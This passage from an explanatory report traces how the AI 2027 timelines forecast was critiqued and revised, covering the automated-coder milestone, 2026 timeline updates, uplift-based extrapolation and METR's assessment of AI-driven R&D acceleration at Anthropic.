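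The argument from infinity does not show when growth speeds up. The horizon could keep doubling steadily until AIs were close to surpassing humans at everything, and the forecast would look much more like the 73-month path than the 37-month one. Lifland and Kokotajlo think this is conceivable but unlikely, and now say they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. They withdrew another argument, that the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it was a sign of faster growth. A shrinking delay would instead mean that recent progress has been slower than release dates suggest, because older models reached their abilities longer before they were released.

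titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it matched the past. The superexponential version fitted METR's earlier measurements poorly, and the multiplier for AI's help with research fell below 1, as if early AI tools had slowed researchers down. Lifland and Kokotajlo traced most of this to the programming error. With the error fixed, the superexponential curve fits much better and the steady one fits worse. They admit that the good fit was partly luck, since they had not checked it before publishing. It is weak support in any case, because many different curves fit so few data points, as titotal showed and they agree.

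They basically agree that the RE-Bench step served no purpose, and blame a lack of time. They also concede that a widely shared graph of time horizons on the *AI 2027* website did not come from the forecasting model. It showed a simplified curve in which each doubling was meant to be 15% easier than the last, and a separate coding error had distorted it.

Lifland and Kokotajlo did not concede titotal's argument that nobody should base life decisions on a model without strong theoretical grounds or a good match with existing data. They answer that people have to make such decisions anyway. Someone deciding whether to go to law school already has to guess how soon AI will transform the job, and Lifland and Kokotajlo think a rough model combined with intuition is a better guide than intuition alone. They have since added a notice to the forecast that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

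## The switch to a less demanding milestone and the forecasts of 2026

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new timelines model with a new headline milestone, the automated coder. It keeps the limit of 5% of compute but drops the superhuman coder's two 30x requirements, one for the number of copies and one for their speed. The AI Futures Project describes the new milestone only briefly, as having "a weaker efficiency requirement" than the superhuman coder.

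### What an automated coder has to do

The test imagines a present-day AI company that loses all its human coders and runs AIs on 5% of its compute instead. If coding goes as fast as it would with the human coders and no AI, the AIs count as an automated coder. In everyday terms, the company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This version is a little looser because it doesn't limit compute and a company might also consider the salaries it would save.

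A company with 500 research engineers might have a model that codes as well as the best engineer in every area, at the same speed and cost. If 5% of the company's compute can run 2,000 agents, they could replace all the engineers and get more done, so the model is an automated coder. To be a superhuman coder, it would need 15,000 agents, each working 30 times faster. In parallel-equivalent labour, it supplies four workers per engineer, and a superhuman coder would supply 27,000. Closing that gap would take another 8 to 19 months at the 2024 rate of progress, based on the two trends in Lifland's December 2025 correction.

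The dates for the two milestones are therefore forecasts of different things. In April 2025 Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, and in December his median for an automated coder was mid-2032. The second date is about two years later even though the milestone is easier, so his expectations had slipped by more than that. Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman coder was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out, and a year later his median for an automated coder was also 2028. Because the second milestone is easier, the matching dates don't mean that he had returned to his original forecast.

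The project also dropped the requirements for 30 times the copies and 30 times the speed from its definition of a superhuman AI researcher. Using 1% of the company's compute, the AI must now match the research taste the company would have if all its researchers were as good as its best one. It must also qualify as an automated coder. A superhuman AI researcher no longer has to be a superhuman coder, as it did under the 2025 definitions.

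### The same threshold, five years later

The new model extends the trend in METR's time horizons, as the simpler of the two 2025 models did. It ties the horizon to effective compute, which combines training compute with improvements in software. The trend slows if growth in compute or the research workforce slows.

The AI Futures Project also used the new model to forecast the old milestone, which allows a fair comparison. With Lifland's parameters at their medians, the old time-horizon model puts the superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one puts it in December 2031. (January 2027 comes from a single run. The old model's median over many simulations was August 2027.) The project attributes the five years to four changes:

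| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Updated parameters, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Less speedup from the AIs that precede the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and research staff | 1 year |
| Counting experiment compute as a limit on research | 1 year |

Both runs end at the superhuman coder, so none of the delay comes from changing the threshold. Only about 0.6 years comes from new evidence, which showed slower growth in 80% time horizons than Lifland's old parameters predicted. Most of the rest comes from building the model differently. The two-year item includes diminishing returns and the programming error, both of which Lifland had also corrected in the old model.

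The five-year difference also depends on the version of the old model. With steady doubling instead of superexponential growth, the old model gives September 2028, and the difference shrinks to 3.25 years.

With Lifland's parameters, the new model's median date for the automated coder was late 2030, about a year before its date for the superhuman coder. Lifland set his own median later, at mid-2032, to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. The model conflicted with Kokotajlo's intuition that the milestone could not be more than five years away, but he mostly went with the model.

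### Faster progress in early 2026

In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts earlier again, bringing Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had revised its time-horizon measurements, and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Both forecasters had thought that horizons were doubling every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now estimated 4 months and Lifland 4.5.

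Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one. At a steady four months per doubling, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months. It reflects his judgement about what an automated coder requires, so not all of the shift in his forecast should count as evidence of faster progress.

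In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion. But the best score in mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, was 74.5%, compared with 85% in the scenario. AI was also speeding up research less than in the scenario, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the speedup at the scenario's start.

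By August they put the overall pace at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. They calculated that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a 75% pace and in early 2028 at a 60% pace. Counting from April 2025, those dates imply that the fictional OpenBrain gets an automated coder around the end of 2026, a few months before Agent-3 becomes a superhuman coder.

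### Forecasting from coding uplift

Kokotajlo had written in December that he would much rather extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's coding, than time horizons. Good data on uplift did not exist, but he doubted that METR could keep measuring horizons for long, because building longer tasks and timing people on them costs far more. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

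In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made uplift their preferred measure in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They were much more confident about how much uplift an automated coder implies than about what time horizon it needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

Their simplest model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Subtracting 1 leaves only the gain from AI, since an uplift of 1 means no help at all. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a gain that doubles every 5 months, and an uplift of 20x when the automated coder arrives. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19:

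log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months.

That gives roughly May 2028. The full AI Futures Model implies an uplift of 32x at the automated coder, which would add less than four months. The other two inputs matter more:

| Inputs | Months to an automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 |
| 32x at the automated coder instead of 20x | 25 |
| 4x in August 2026 instead of 2x | 13 |
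| 1.2x in August 2026 instead of 2x | 33 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months instead of 5 | 15 |

The alternatives for August come from disagreements about how much AI raises productivity. In an internal April 2026 survey, Anthropic employees reported an average uplift of 4x. A METR study had found only 1.04x to 1.2x, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that Anthropic's AIs were as useful as having its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times faster.

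The 3.5-month doubling time also comes from Anthropic's surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain above 1x rose twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey followed an unusually large jump in capabilities with Mythos Preview. If employees exaggerate by about the same proportion every time, the surveys could still give roughly the right growth rate. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

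Uplift can reach 20x by the time AIs match humans at coding, because uplift measures people and AI working together, whereas the test for an automated coder measures the AI alone. Suppose an AI can do 95% of a company's coding instantly and cannot do the other 5% at all. If people do that 5%, coding goes 20 times faster, but without them the AI can't finish a project. It becomes an automated coder only when it can do the last 5% about as well as the humans.

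The forecasters also extrapolated AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. They found this mildly encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because each method depends on guesses by the same few people. The forecasters acknowledged that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his inputs.

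### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Less than three months later, much larger changes followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had spent 11 weeks examining the company's data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3.

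The published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

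METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it. Outsiders cannot check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to the original rate of 1 gives about the same figure. They estimated that this put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, which predicted the fastest progress, had put the chance of so large a speedup by November below 4%.

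Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Now all the forecasters expected one in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development much. When they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7x speedup, the median was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2x speedup in May 2026 moved the median later, because growth from 1.2x to 1.7x is slower than in most of those simulations. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They did not firmly conclude why their model had been wrong.

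The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found METR's findings unsurprising and agreed that timelines should shorten. But in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### How 1.7x compares with a superhuman coder

The 5x speedup that Kokotajlo and Lifland expected from a superhuman coder applies only to software progress, while Anthropic's 1.7x applies to overall progress, about half of which *AI 2027* attributes to added compute. If AI does not affect that half, a superhuman coder would make overall progress (1 + 5) ÷ 2 = 3 times as fast. Anthropic's 1.7x would correspond to software progress 2.4 times as fast, since (1 + 2.4) ÷ 2 = 1.7. That is an increase of 1.4 over the normal speed, about a third of the increase of 4 that Kokotajlo and Lifland expected.

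The scenario makes the gap look smaller. Agent-3 only roughly doubles OpenBrain's overall progress, and it becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027, a month before the date five months after November 2026. A reader could easily conclude that Anthropic already has a superhuman coder, or nearly does.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment, estimates that software progress must be two to three times as fast for AI to roughly double overall progress. If research depends equally on labour and experiment compute, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast (the square of the speedup) to achieve this with the same compute. She raises this to about 10x because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic staff report about 12x in informal polls.

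Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later doubted both the polls and the explanation. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR ruled out training compute as the main cause but not experiment compute. If experiment compute had grown at twice its usual rate, that alone could have made progress 1.24 times as fast. A company has good reason to give more chips to researchers who have become more productive, so he expects the extra experiment compute to matter about as much as AI's help with the work.

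He also points out that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, a much smaller uplift than 12x, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. The 98% comes from squaring the speedup, as Lifland's correction does, so that each researcher counts as 49. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their headcount to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speedup of only about 1.3x. The total speedup at OpenAI should be higher, because the comparison leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, but the answers are still a good reason to distrust the polls.

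Even a true 12x speedup in research would not show that Anthropic had a superhuman coder or an automated coder. Researchers could be 12 times faster while people still did 8% of the work, including coding that no AI could do. The speedup also doesn't measure how many agents the company could run per engineer on 5% of its compute, or how long each agent would take to do a task that the company's best engineer could do. Some of the gain could come from AI's help in choosing experiments, which the definition of a superhuman coder leaves out.

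The forecast for 2027 also leaves open whether the threshold set in April 2025 would be met. A superhuman AI researcher that arrived that year could make human researchers unnecessary and still run too slowly, or in too few copies, to meet it.
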